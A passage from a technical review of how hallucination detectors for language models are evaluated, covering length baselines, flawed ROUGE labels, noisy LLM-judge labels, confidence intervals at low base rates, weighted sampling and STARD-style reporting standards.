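- **Incomplete answer keys:** if the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, another correct answer counts as a hallucination, and the detector learns to distrust that kind of question.

They then divided ParaRel, one of the data sets, so that the test topics didn't appear in training. The question-only classifier's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58, while that of a probe on Llama's activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70, so the probe's lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13. The probe was using some information about what the model knew, but the original test made this hard to see.

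Seo and colleagues call a detector's reliance on the question "benchmark hacking". That is a little harsh, since when users keep asking about the same topics, an operator would benefit from a detector that has learned which ones the chatbot handles badly, though the benefit disappears when the topics change.

Paired sets such as HaluEval don't have this problem. Every question has both a right and a wrong answer, so a classifier that sees only the question can't get an AUROC above 0.5. But pairing is unfair to agreement methods that look only at newly sampled answers. Such a method gives the same score to both answers in a pair, so its AUROC is 0.5 however well it would work on the model's own answers.

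Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, found this pattern in tests on four data sets, including HaluEval. A linear probe scored between 0.904 and 1.000, and no sampling method scored above 0.541. Aiersilan attributes the low scores to the paired labels, not the methods. The high scores also need caution, because a probe can detect an answer's writing style from the activations. A classifier given only the answers would show how much style contributed to the probe's scores.

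### Shuffled labels

Another common check is to shuffle the labels and see whether the detector still appears to work. In *The Detectability Gap*, shuffling reduced detection to chance, and replacing the detector's inputs with random numbers gave AUROCs within 0.06 of 0.5. This is good evidence that test answers hadn't leaked into the training data, and the 0.06 is a rough estimate of how large a difference chance can produce.

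Shuffling the labels can't detect a leak in the wording of the answers, because it also breaks the link between wording and label. One method in *PARALLAX* scored 1.000 on HaluEval, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu call an artefact, but it averaged 0.500 with shuffled labels.

They also shuffled only the test labels and didn't retrain the detector. Any set of scores has an average AUROC of 0.5 against random labels, so every detector passes this version of the check. To make the check informative, researchers have to shuffle the training labels, retrain the detector and test it on the true labels.

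### Testing again on freely generated answers

The most direct check is to repeat the test on answers that a model gave in the ordinary way. This also takes the most work, because someone has to label the answers afterwards.

One compromise is what Belikova and Rykov call semi-natural data, in which the model makes its own mistakes but researchers arrange conditions that make them more likely. In building PsiloQA, for example, researchers withheld the text that the model needed to answer the questions. This yields more hallucinations for the same labelling effort, without anyone asking the model to be wrong. However, a model that lacks the source text may make different mistakes from one that misreads it.

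Detectors trained on artificial errors can still catch real ones. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B in *HalluPeer* was trained only on inserted errors, yet it missed none of the real reviewers' hallucinations. However, it raised 252 false alarms on the real reviews, compared with the roughly 46 expected from its false positive rate on the artificial test.

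## Can the length of an answer do as well as a detector?

On HaluEval, many detectors don't easily beat a rule that flags long answers without checking any facts. On the question-answering part, flagging every answer longer than 27 characters is right 93.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for GPT-3.5, which reads the answers.

| Part of HaluEval | Accuracy of the best length threshold | Accuracy of GPT-3.5 |
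|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Dialogue | 82.6% | 72.4% |
| Summaries | 67.4% | 58.5% |

These thresholds are the best ones for the same answers they are scored on, which inflates their scores, but the effect should be small because there is only one number to choose. On question answering, the length rule also beats Lynx, which got 88.4%.

The rule works because ChatGPT's invented answers tend to be longer than HotpotQA's own, though it misses short ones such as "Labour Party". It would be useless for most chatbots, since few of their answers are 27 characters or shorter. To test whether length is related to a model's own mistakes, researchers need answers that models gave freely.

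### Length against six detectors

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) ran that test with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The questions were 3,610 Google searches from NQ-Open, 3,842 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 4,150 questions from SQuAD, without the passages that contain the answers. Each model gave one main answer to each question, then ten more at a setting that makes answers vary. GPT-4o-mini labelled each main answer correct, incorrect or a refusal by comparing it with the reference answer. Refusals counted as hallucinations.

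The researchers tried three scores based on length:

- **Length:** how long the main answer is.
- **Mean length:** the average length of the ten extra answers.
- **Length spread:** the standard deviation of those ten lengths.

The first needs only the answer that the user sees. The other two cost as much sampling as semantic entropy does.

The table gives each score's AUROC, averaged over the three question sets, and its correlation with answer length. The prompts included five example answers. Length-normalised entropy measures the generator's uncertainty, adjusted for length. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet measure how spread out the generator's internal states are.

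| Score | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 | 0.841 | −0.423 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.436 | 0.631 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 | 0.305 | −0.753 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.826 | 0.894 |
| eRank | 0.678 | 0.697 | 0.763 | 0.803 |
| LogDet | 0.648 | 0.641 | −0.185 | 0.311 |
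| Length | 0.671 | 0.693 | | |
| Mean length | 0.721 | 0.713 | | |
| Length spread | 0.751 | 0.610 | | |

No length score beats the best detector on either model. But averaged over the two models, mean length (0.717) beats perplexity, length-normalised entropy, eRank and LogDet. It is about level with Eigenscore and behind only semantic entropy (0.75). Length spread is the best of the three length scores on Llama but the worst score in the table on Mistral, so an operator couldn't safely pick it in advance.

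Janiak and colleagues write that length often matches or exceeds more complex methods, and their introduction names semantic entropy as an example. That example is weak, because across the six combinations of model and question set, a length score beats semantic entropy only once, by 0.705 to 0.698, and ties with it once.

Matching these detectors also doesn't require much accuracy. If scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.717 means a false positive rate of about 51% at 80% recall. At a 2% base rate, precision would be about 3%. Semantic entropy would get about 3.5%, and neither would be much use to a hospital.

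The correlations suggest that some detectors are partly measuring length. On Mistral, Eigenscore's correlation with length is 0.894, and its AUROC is almost the same as that of length alone. Eigenscore may also measure something else, because on Llama, where the correlation is nearly as strong, its AUROC is 0.076 higher than that of length.

Two features of the test affect the comparison.

*The Illusion of Progress* may have reversed the scale of scores that ranked answers backwards, as Li and colleagues did in *OpenHalDet*. None of the 216 AUROCs in its appendix tables is below 0.5, though many are close to it. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, perplexity has an AUROC of 0.632 but an average precision of 0.520, when random scores would get about 0.642. Those two results are hard to reconcile unless the scale was reversed. If it was, Mistral's wrong answers tended to have lower perplexity than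 its right ones, and someone who used perplexity in the usual direction would get an AUROC of about 0.37. The average precision of plain length is above the random level in all six combinations, so length seems not to have needed reversing.

The other explanation is refusals. Llama refused to answer 692 of the NQ-Open questions and 924 of the SQuAD ones, and these refusals make up more than a quarter of the answers counted as hallucinations on each set. A refusal is usually a full sentence, while a right answer may be a single name. Length can therefore score well by finding refusals, which can be identified without a detector. Llama's results fit this explanation. Length has an AUROC of about 0.69 on those two sets and 0.64 on TriviaQA, where Llama refused only 95 times.

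### Labels that punish long answers

Many earlier studies didn't use a language model to label their test answers. They used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that researchers designed for judging summaries. The version called ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has *L* words, the answer has *n* and the reference has *r*, the score is:

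$$\text{ROUGE-L F1} = \frac{2L}{n + r}$$

A common convention is to label an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE score against the reference answer is below 0.3. Suppose the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference is "1813", and the model replies that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813. In Janiak and colleagues' version of this example, the reply has 12 words, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15, and the convention labels it a hallucination even though it is correct.

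An answer that contains the whole reference still scores below 0.3 if it is more than about 5.7 times as long as the reference, so a six-word answer fails when the reference is one word. The measure can also pass a wrong answer. For example, "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

ROUGE labels make answer length look like an excellent detector. When the prompt contained no example answers, Mistral gave long answers, and ROUGE labeled only 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers correct, while GPT-4o-mini labeled 39.0% correct. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.934 against the ROUGE labels and 0.634 against GPT-4o-mini's. Averaged over the three question sets, length had an AUROC of 0.908 against the ROUGE labels, compared with 0.817 for the best real detector.

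Repeating text had a similar effect. The researchers duplicated sentences in Mistral's NQ-Open answers without adding new facts, and the AUROC against ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

To check the labels, three people judged each of 200 Mistral answers. The published precision, recall and agreement figures imply that 70 of the 200 were hallucinated. ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini each caught 67 of them, but ROUGE also flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers, while GPT-4o-mini flagged 24. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so neither false positive rate applies to ordinary answers. When the two conflicted, people still sided with GPT-4o-mini much more often.

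The abstract reports that detectors' performance drops by up to 45.9% with better labels. That figure is for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where AUROC fell from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini labels. The drop of 0.268 is 45.9% of the lower score, but 31.5% of the starting score, which is the base most readers would assume.

Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing gets an AUROC of 0.5, not 0. Perplexity's margin over guessing shrank by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084. That drop was an extreme case, and on Llama perplexity's average AUROC rose slightly with the better labels, from 0.715 to 0.725.

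### Random and shared errors in the labels

Wrong labels don't always flatter a detector. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, separate two cases.

If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the detector's score, they pull every AUROC towards 0.5. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and *b* the share labelled hallucinated that really are hallucinated. The formula that Santilli and colleagues derive simplifies to:

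$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (a + b - 1)\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

With *a* and *b* both at 0.9, the example detector's AUROC would fall from 0.85 to 0.78. Every other detector would lose the same fraction of its margin above 0.5, so the detectors' ranking wouldn't change.

If the label errors and the detector's score both depend on the same thing, such as length, the measured AUROC can be higher than the true one, and the ranking of detectors can change. This seems to have happened with Mistral. Random label errors can't raise an AUROC that is above 0.5, yet perplexity, Eigenscore and length all had higher AUROCs against the less accurate labels.

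Santilli and colleagues then labelled the same answers in seven ways, across four models, four question sets and eight detection methods. Length was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or text-embedding similarity, but it came last when they came from an LLM judge.

They also trained the same kind of probe on two sets of labels. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and answer length, ignoring the sign, was 0.7 with labels based on word overlap (ROUGE) and 0.0 with labels from an LLM judge. A probe trained on ROUGE labels can therefore end up mostly measuring answer length.

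Human ratings give some reason to prefer the LLM judge to ROUGE-L. Four people rated each of 450 answers, and Cohen's kappa between pairs of them was 0.83 to 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's kappa with each person was 0.80 to 0.85, while ROUGE-L with the 0.3 threshold scored about 0.2.

The two studies differ on how well answer length detects hallucinations when an LLM judge writes the labels. A likely reason is that their prompts differed. Janiak and colleagues asked for the briefest possible answer, and the models sometimes gave a name and sometimes a paragraph. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which leaves much less variation in length for a detector to use.

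### Why long answers are wrong more often

Length can help predict hallucinations because the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of claims, as in GPT-5's legal answers. Suppose a chatbot has the same 1.5% error rate per claim, with independent errors, and gives equal numbers of 5-claim and 20-claim answers. About 7% of the short answers and 26% of the long ones will contain a hallucination. Flagging the long answers gives an AUROC of 0.67, about the same as using length on Llama's answers.

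Answers flagged for their length are more likely to contain a mistake, but they also take four times as long to check. A reviewer finds no more errors per claim checked than by reading answers at random.

Length can also reflect how unsure the model is. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model is better at following an instruction to be brief when it is confident. When they rewrote TriviaQA questions to be vague, accuracy fell from 66.4% to 56.4% and the answers became longer.

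They also asked the same questions with four instructions about length.

| Instruction | Correct answers | Average length of wrong answers ÷ right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 69.7% | 2.23 |
| Short | 69.8% | 2.10 |
| Regular | 63.4% | 1.35 |
| Long | 60.4% | 1.00 |

Asking for longer answers made the model less accurate, which supports the idea that length causes some errors. But it also removed the difference in length between right and wrong answers, so the operator's instructions can determine whether length works as a detector. The choice of model can also determine this, since a larger model may give longer answers with fewer mistakes, as Llama-3.3-70B did on TriviaQA.

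### Chest X-rays and financial filings

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) overstates the case for using answer length to detect hallucinations. Wang and Li gave 856 chest X-rays to six models with three kinds of prompt, which produced 15,408 outputs. A program matched keywords in each output against findings from the radiologists' reports and counted both invented and missed findings as hallucinations.

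Hallucinated outputs averaged 1,297 characters and the others 402. Length had an AUROC of 0.782 overall and between 0.712 and 0.908 on individual models. Wang and Li recommend using length, which takes little compute to measure, to decide which outputs a person should review.

The type of prompt explains much of this. The last column below averages the published rates for the six models.

| Prompt | AUROC of length | Hallucinated outputs |
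|---|---|---|
| Suggest possible diagnoses | 0.789 | 95% |
| Describe all findings | 0.645 | 87% |
| Is there evidence of this finding? | 0.449 | 33% |

The yes/no question produces short outputs with few hallucinations, while the other two prompts produce long outputs with many. Scoring each output only by its prompt's hallucination rate gives an AUROC of 0.84, higher than the 0.782 from scoring by length. On the yes/no question alone, length predicts hallucinations slightly worse than guessing.

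The 0.789 for diagnoses is also doubtful. One of the six models, BiomedCLIP, picks findings from a fixed list, and its diagnoses average 128 characters. The averages for the other five models range from 1,399 to 2,752. BiomedCLIP produced about two thirds of the diagnoses without hallucinations, so the 0.789 largely reflects how well length separates BiomedCLIP from the other models.

The best threshold, 745 characters, has a recall of 0.687 and a false positive rate of 0.107. Because about 72% of all the outputs are hallucinated, its precision on this data is about 94%. Its F1 is about 0.79, lower than the 0.84 from flagging every output. At a 2% base rate, the same error rates would give a precision of 12%, close to the example detector's 14%. But the rule would flag very few outputs at a hospital that mostly asked yes/no questions, because few answers would be longer than 745 characters.

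Financial test data has a similar problem. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, analysed PHANTOM, a set of questions about documents that companies file with the US financial regulator. Across its 15,443 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the wrong answers average 76.5 words and the right ones 35.0.

The shortest hallucination has 28 words, so a rule that flags every answer of 28 words or more catches all the hallucinations. It also flags fewer than half of the correct answers. Raising the threshold to about 55 words gives a recall of roughly 0.75 and a false positive rate of roughly 0.25.

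In PHANTOM, the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote both the right and the wrong answers, so the difference in their lengths can't come from having two authors, as it could in HaluEval. A model that has to add a falsehood tends to write more.

How well answer length detects errors depends on the kind of error. The researchers generated new wrong answers of nine kinds. Those with a changed number or name averaged 47 to 52 words, while those with faulty reasoning or in PHANTOM's original style averaged 87 to 89. A length threshold would mostly catch the long kinds. Their LLM-based detector had the opposite weakness, missing 46.8% of the PHANTOM-style errors but only 6.8% of the changed numbers.

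### Measuring a detector within length bands

Researchers can test whether a detector does more than measure length by grouping the test answers by length and calculating the AUROC separately in each group. In the invented chatbot with 5-claim and 20-claim answers, flagging long answers has an AUROC of 0.67 overall but 0.5 within each group. A detector that checks claims would keep most of its AUROC within each group.

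Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, did this for AI agents that call software tools. They counted invented details as hallucinations, such as a flight date the user never gave, along with calls to the wrong tool. They compared the Latent Critic, a small add-on that reads the agent's internal states, with a fine-tuned language model that judges the text of the call.

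| Length of the tool call in characters | Hallucinated | Latent Critic, AUROC | Text judge, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 44.7% | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90–127 | 60.8% | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| 128–173 | 58.4% | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174–853 | 69.7% | 0.955 | 0.903 |
| Longest tenth (292 or more) | 64.5% | 0.865 | 0.803 |

Longer calls are hallucinated more often, but the length band alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.59. Both detectors stay far above 0.5 within every band, so length can't explain much of their performance. The Latent Critic does better than the text judge in every band. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also measured the correlation between length and the detectors' mistakes. It was at most 0.091 in absolute value for the Latent Critic and 0.173 for the text judge.

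Publishing the share of hallucinated calls in each length band is good practice because it shows how much length could help predict hallucinations. The bands could be narrower, though. The fourth covers calls from 174 to 853 characters, so length could still matter a lot within it. The longest tenth contains only 31 calls, and the standard deviations there are 0.080 and 0.106, so neither the drop in that row nor the gap between the detectors is reliable.

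Small bands are a bigger problem when hallucinations are rare. At a 2% base rate, 1,000 answers contain 20 hallucinations, or about five in each of four length bands. With only five, the measured AUROC could easily be anywhere from about 0.64 to 1 when the true value is 0.85. Adding more of the generator's own hallucinations to the test set fixes this, but adding hallucinations written specially for the test would bring back the difference in length that the bands are meant to remove.

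## How can a detector be tested and reported when hallucinations are rare?

When a generator rarely hallucinates, collecting more of its own hallucinations for a test set takes a lot of labelling, so small test sets contain very few. Hallucination labels are also harder to trust at low base rates, because even an accurate labeller can wrongly mark more correct answers as hallucinations than there are real hallucinations.

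### Twenty hallucinations in a thousand answers

Suppose a hospital picks 1,000 answers at random from its chatbot's log and has people label them. At a 2% base rate, about 20 are hallucinated. The example detector flags 16 of them, so its measured recall is 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.92. That interval comes from the Wilson formula, in which *p* is the measured share, *n* is the number of items behind it, and *z* is 1.96:

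$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

A more cautious method, based on exact binomial probabilities, gives the 0.56 to 0.94 quoted earlier. The simpler textbook formula, *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.62 to 0.98. This formula fails when a detector catches all 20 hallucinations, because it gives an interval from 1 to 1. Wilson's interval runs from 0.84 to 1 in that case. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which tests error detectors on mathematics problems, uses Wilson intervals because the simpler formula is unreliable at small counts. Its smallest test has 80 errors.

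Measuring a recall of 0.80 to within 0.05 takes about 250 hallucinated answers, and finding that many takes roughly 12,300 answers picked at random. The false positive rate is much easier to measure. With 98 false alarms among 980 correct answers, its interval is 0.083 to 0.120.

The test on real peer reviews in *HalluPeer* is almost exactly this size, with 20 hallucinated reviews among 1,161. The paper gives full counts but no intervals, so the intervals below are calculated from those counts.

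| Detector | Hallucinations caught | Recall, 95% interval | False alarms | Precision, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 of 20 | 0.64 to 0.95 | 3 | 64% to 95% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 of 20 | 0.84 to 1 | 252 | 5% to 11% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 of 20 | 0.76 to 0.99 | 337 | 3% to 8% |

The researchers call recall the primary measure because hallucinations are so rare, but the test is too small to rank these detectors by recall. The fine-tuned model caught three hallucinations that Opus missed, and Opus caught none that the fine-tuned model missed. If the two were equally good at catching hallucinations, all three disagreements would still favour the same model a quarter of the time. Opus raised 3 false alarms and the fine-tuned model raised 252. That difference is far too large to be chance, and it makes Opus the better tool for anyone who has to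 read the flags.

Opus's false positive rate is based on three false alarms, so it is still uncertain in relative terms, with an interval of 0.09% to 0.77%. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows how the uncertainty of a precision forecast follows from the relative errors of recall and the false positive rate. If only 0.5% of reviews were hallucinated and Opus's recall were exactly 0.85, its precision could range from 36% to 83%. Testing a very good detector therefore takes many more correct answers than testing a mediocre one.

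Small samples also make ROC and precision-recall curves uncertain. With 20 hallucinated and 980 correct answers, an AUROC of 0.85 has an interval of about 0.74 to 0.96. The left end of a precision-recall curve is especially unstable. Precision at 10% recall is 1 if the two top-ranked answers are both hallucinated, but it falls to 0.67 if one correct answer ranks above them.

*Resolving power*, by Colin Beam, measures how much this matters when people use the area under each curve to compare detectors. Beam simulated 10,000 items at base rates from 1% to 50%, and converted the uncertainty in average precision into the equivalent uncertainty in AUROC. Average precision was typically about 10% less exact than AUROC, and about 30% less exact for weak detectors at low base rates. It was more exact only for detectors with an AUROC of 0.95 and base rates of 20% or less. On real hospital data, with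 6,277 readmissions among 69,973 records and a weak model, the converted interval for average precision was over 70% wider than AUROC's. So average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, usually needs more data than AUROC to tell two detectors apart.

### Labelling more of the high-scoring answers

The hospital can find more hallucinations for the same money by labelling more of the answers that the detector scores highly. It then weights each labelled answer by the number of logged answers it represents.

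Suppose the log holds 100,000 answers, 2,000 of them hallucinated, and the example detector also gives each answer a score. Suppose too that most of the hallucinations it misses score just below the threshold.

| Answers | In the log | Hallucinated in the log | Labels in a random sample | Labels in a weighted sample | Hallucinations found by the weighted sample | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
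| Flagged | 11,400 | 1,600 | 114 | 300 | 42 | 38 |
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 350 | 100 | 400 | 14 | 25 |
| Lowest scores | 78,600 | 50 | 786 | 300 | 0.2 | 262 |

After weighting, the 42 flagged hallucinations represent 42 × 38, or about 1,600, and the 14 near the threshold represent 350. The weighted sample finds 56 hallucinations, compared with 20 in a random sample. Its margin of error on recall is about ±0.12 instead of ±0.18, and matching that would take about 2,000 random labels. The margin on precision also falls, from ±0.06 to ±0.04.

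About one time in six, the 300 low-scoring answers in the bottom row will include a hallucination. It counts as 262 hallucinations, which would move the estimated recall from 0.82 to 0.72. The estimates are right on average, but an unlucky sample can put them far off.

A poor design can also do worse than random sampling. If the hospital labelled 500 flagged and 500 unflagged answers without sampling those near the threshold separately, its margin on precision would halve, but its margin on recall would grow to 0.21. This is because recall depends on the misses, which are scattered among 88,600 unflagged answers.

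The gain from such methods depends on the data. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, estimated how often a deployed classifier was wrong by dividing the items into groups and, within each group, favouring those the classifier had probably got wrong. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which the classifier had a 1% error rate, the mean squared error with 100 labels was about nine times smaller than with random sampling. On a set of breast cancer records, it was 1.65 times smaller. Favouring likely errors without dividing the items into groups did slightly worse than random sampling on the breast cancer records, but on another set of digits it beat the combined method, reducing the mean squared error by a factor of 3.44 rather than 2.20.

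Earlier work does not support any simple rule for choosing between the two techniques. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes sampling by groups as the less effective technique, and *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) uses weights based on the classifier's predicted probabilities to measure rare categories with few labels. The breast cancer result is a reason to keep some grouping when the quality of the detector's scores is unknown.

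A weighted sample is also tailored to the detector that produced the scores. Another detector may miss different hallucinations, and the sample could contain few of them. To compare several detectors, the hospital would have to select answers using all their scores and record each answer's chance of selection.

Checking only flagged answers takes even less labelling, but it measures precision, not recall. In a separate test on 13,803 real reviews, *HalluPeer* checked 200 of its detector's flags and confirmed 11 (5.5%), close to the 7% precision on the fully labelled set.

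Weighting labelled items is also a better way to reach a realistic base rate than discarding them. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers software that detects AI agents under an attacker's control. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers discarded attacks until they made up only 2% of the test cases. For one detector, the resulting interval was 2.46 times as wide as when the researchers kept every attack and gave each one less weight.

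### Labels from an imperfect judge

Suppose an LLM judge has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, much better than the labeller that Obeso and colleagues audited. Among the hospital's 1,000 answers, it labels 19 of the 20 hallucinated ones and 49 of the 980 correct ones as hallucinated, so 49 of its 68 "hallucinated" labels are wrong.

The next table scores three detectors against those labels. The example detector's figures assume that its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's.

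| Detector | True recall | Recall against the labels | True precision | Precision against the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect detector | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Example detector | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| The judge itself | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

The perfect detector has the lowest measured recall of the three because it doesn't flag the 49 correct answers that the judge mislabeled as hallucinations. A detector scores higher when it makes the same mistakes as the judge, as Chen and colleagues found when they scored a detector built on their judge's prompt.

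The most direct remedy is for people to check the judge's positive labels. Here that means reading 68 answers, which removes most of the damage from the judge's mistakes. The hallucination that the judge missed would still count as correct, so people should also read the answers that the detector flagged but the judge labeled correct. For the example detector, that adds about 94 answers, making 162 in all. If the judge and the detector make unrelated mistakes, both will miss only about one hallucination in 100.

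People make mistakes too, but they now have fewer answers to label. Someone who wrongly marks 5% of correct answers as hallucinations would mislabel about 7 of the 162, compared with 49 of all 1,000. A second, independent reader would catch most of those mistakes. The readers shouldn't know which answers the detector flagged, since that could sway them. The experts who labelled the 1,161 reviews for *HalluPeer* worked without seeing any detector's output.

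The other remedy is arithmetic. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It estimates the true base rate from the share of answers that the judge marks:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{share marked} - \text{judge's false positive rate}}{\text{judge's recall} - \text{judge's false positive rate}}$$

For the hospital this gives (0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is correct. The judge's error rates have to come from a calibration set of answers that people have also labelled.

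When hallucinations are rare, the correction depends heavily on the estimate of the judge's false positive rate. If the judge wrongly marked 10 of 200 correct answers in the calibration set, the interval for that rate is 2.7% to 9.0%. A rate of 3% would give a base rate of 4.1%, and a rate of 7% would give a negative one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a weak judge. At a low base rate, the correction is unreliable even for a strong judge, because the numerator is a small difference between two uncertain numbers.

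*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends publishing an interval with the corrected figure, and proposes a way to divide the calibration labels that narrows the interval. At a 2% base rate, most of those labels should go to correct answers.

The same formula can correct a detector's recall if we apply it separately to flagged and unflagged answers. The judge marks as hallucinations about 20 of the example detector's 114 flagged answers and 48 of the 886 others. The formula corrects these counts to 16 and 4, so recall is 16/20, or 0.80.

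This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate in both groups. Suppose it wrongly labels as hallucinations 14% of the correct answers that the detector flags and 4% of those the detector passes. The judge still makes 49 false labels in total, but the formula now gives 26 hallucinations among the flagged answers and −6 among the others, for a recall of 1.3. The researcher can tell that this result is wrong because recall cannot exceed 1, but a smaller overlap between the judge's mistakes and the detector's would produce a believable recall that is too high.

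### What a report should contain

Medicine has had a standard for reporting the accuracy of diagnostic tests since 2003. In *STARD 2015*, Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) list 30 items that every accuracy study should report. Their "index test" corresponds to the detector and their "reference standard" to the labels. They also state that a test's recall and false positive rate vary with the patients, the setting and the definition of the disease.

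The table below lists what readers need to work out a hallucination detector's value in their own setting, with the nearest items in STARD.

| What to report | Nearest STARD items |
|---|---|
| Recall and false positive rate at a stated threshold, with the four counts | 23, 24 |
| How the threshold was chosen, and on which answers | 12a |
| Base rate of the test set, and how the answers were selected | 6 to 9, 23 |
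| Precision at two or three plausible base rates | None |
| Intervals, and the number of hallucinated answers | 18, 24 |
| Results for each generator | 17 |
| Trivial baselines | None |
| Abstentions, refusals and dropped answers | 15, 16 |
| Labelling rule, labellers, and whether they saw the detector's output | 10b to 13b |

A report should give the threshold its own line because a threshold chosen to reach a target may miss it on new data. In the study of hijacked agents, the researchers set one detector's threshold to reach a recall of 0.80, but its recall on the test set was 0.682. *Auditing the Judge* avoids this problem by having every detector flag the same number of items, which also suits a hospital that can read only, say, 50 answers a day. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports the share of answers flagged minus the base rate, a quick check for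 over-flagging. For the example detector at a 2% base rate, the difference is 9.4 percentage points.

A base rate is of limited use without a description of the correct answers, because precision also depends on how hard they are to tell from hallucinations. At a 2% attack rate, one detector of hijacked agents had a precision of 0.117 when every harmless case was ordinary, 0.076 when 27% of the harmless cases were hard to tell from attacks, and 0.039 when all of them were.

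A result pooled across settings may not describe any of them. The market-event detector that Huang and colleagues studied had a pooled precision of 41%, far from its precision on any of the three sets. Results also differ between generators, as they do for the six models in RAGTruth.

Confidence intervals should treat answers, rather than sentences or tokens, as the independent units, because mistakes within an answer tend to occur together. A bootstrap does this by redrawing whole answers from the test set at random, with repeats, and recalculating the measure many times. It doesn't help when the detector caught all 20 hallucinations in a test, because every redrawn set also gives a recall of 1. To compare detectors, *Auditing the Judge* redraws the same items for both, rather than subtracting one detector's interval from the other's.

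Abstentions can hide missed hallucinations. If the example detector declines to judge 200 answers that include 10 of the 20 hallucinations, and catches 8 of the other 10, its recall is 0.80 on the answers it judged and 0.40 overall. Kim and colleagues report their citation checker's abstentions separately for this reason. Studies also need a rule for counting the generator's refusals, since some drop them and others count them as hallucinations.

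STARD has no item for trivial baselines. For hallucination detectors, the obvious ones are flagging everything, flagging long answers, and using a simple classifier that sees only the answer. In one comparison of detectors for hijacked agents, only a word-count method kept its precision above 0.5 at a 2% attack rate. This is a reason to check whether the wording of the test cases gives away the attacks.

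STARD also asks for a registration number and a protocol written in advance. These would stop researchers from choosing a threshold, a base rate or a favourable generator after seeing the results, but none of the detector studies described above mentions either.

A checklist doesn't guarantee good reports. Reviews of the 2003 version of STARD found that studies reported only 1.4 more items on average after its publication. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 ultrasound studies, which reported 19.7 of the 30 items on average. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu et al., 2025) has since added or modified 18 items for AI tests, including data handling and fairness. Detector researchers can often publish each test answer's score, label and generator,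 which is easier for them than for most medical researchers, who must protect patients' records. Readers can then calculate nearly everything in the table.

### One published detector, filled in

The paper by Obeso and colleagues is one of the more open reports. The table covers its best detector, the LoRA probe, on long answers that Llama-3.3-70B wrote to LongFact prompts.

| Item | What the paper discloses |
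|---|---|
| Unit | Each name, date, citation or similar entity, scored by its highest-scoring token |
| Recall and false positive rate | 0.723 at 0.10 |
| Threshold for that result | **Not disclosed** |
| How the threshold was chosen | To give a 10% false positive rate; the answers used are **not disclosed** |
| Four counts | **Not disclosed** |
| Test answers | Responses to 1,000 prompts that ask for as many specific details as possible |
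| Base rate of the test set | **Not disclosed** for long answers |
| Precision at base rates of 2%, 10% and 20% | **Not disclosed**; 13%, 45% and 64% by calculation |
| Intervals | **Not disclosed** for the main results |
| Recall for other generators, at the same false positive rate | Gemma-2-9B 0.621, Qwen-2.5-7B 0.665, Mistral-Small-24B 0.676, Llama-3.1-8B 0.680 |
| Trivial baselines | **Not disclosed**; the comparisons are with entropy, perplexity, semantic entropy and the model's own judgement |
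| Abstentions | The detector always gives a score |
| Labelling rule | Claude 4 Sonnet searches the web; "not supported" and "insufficient information" both count as hallucinated |
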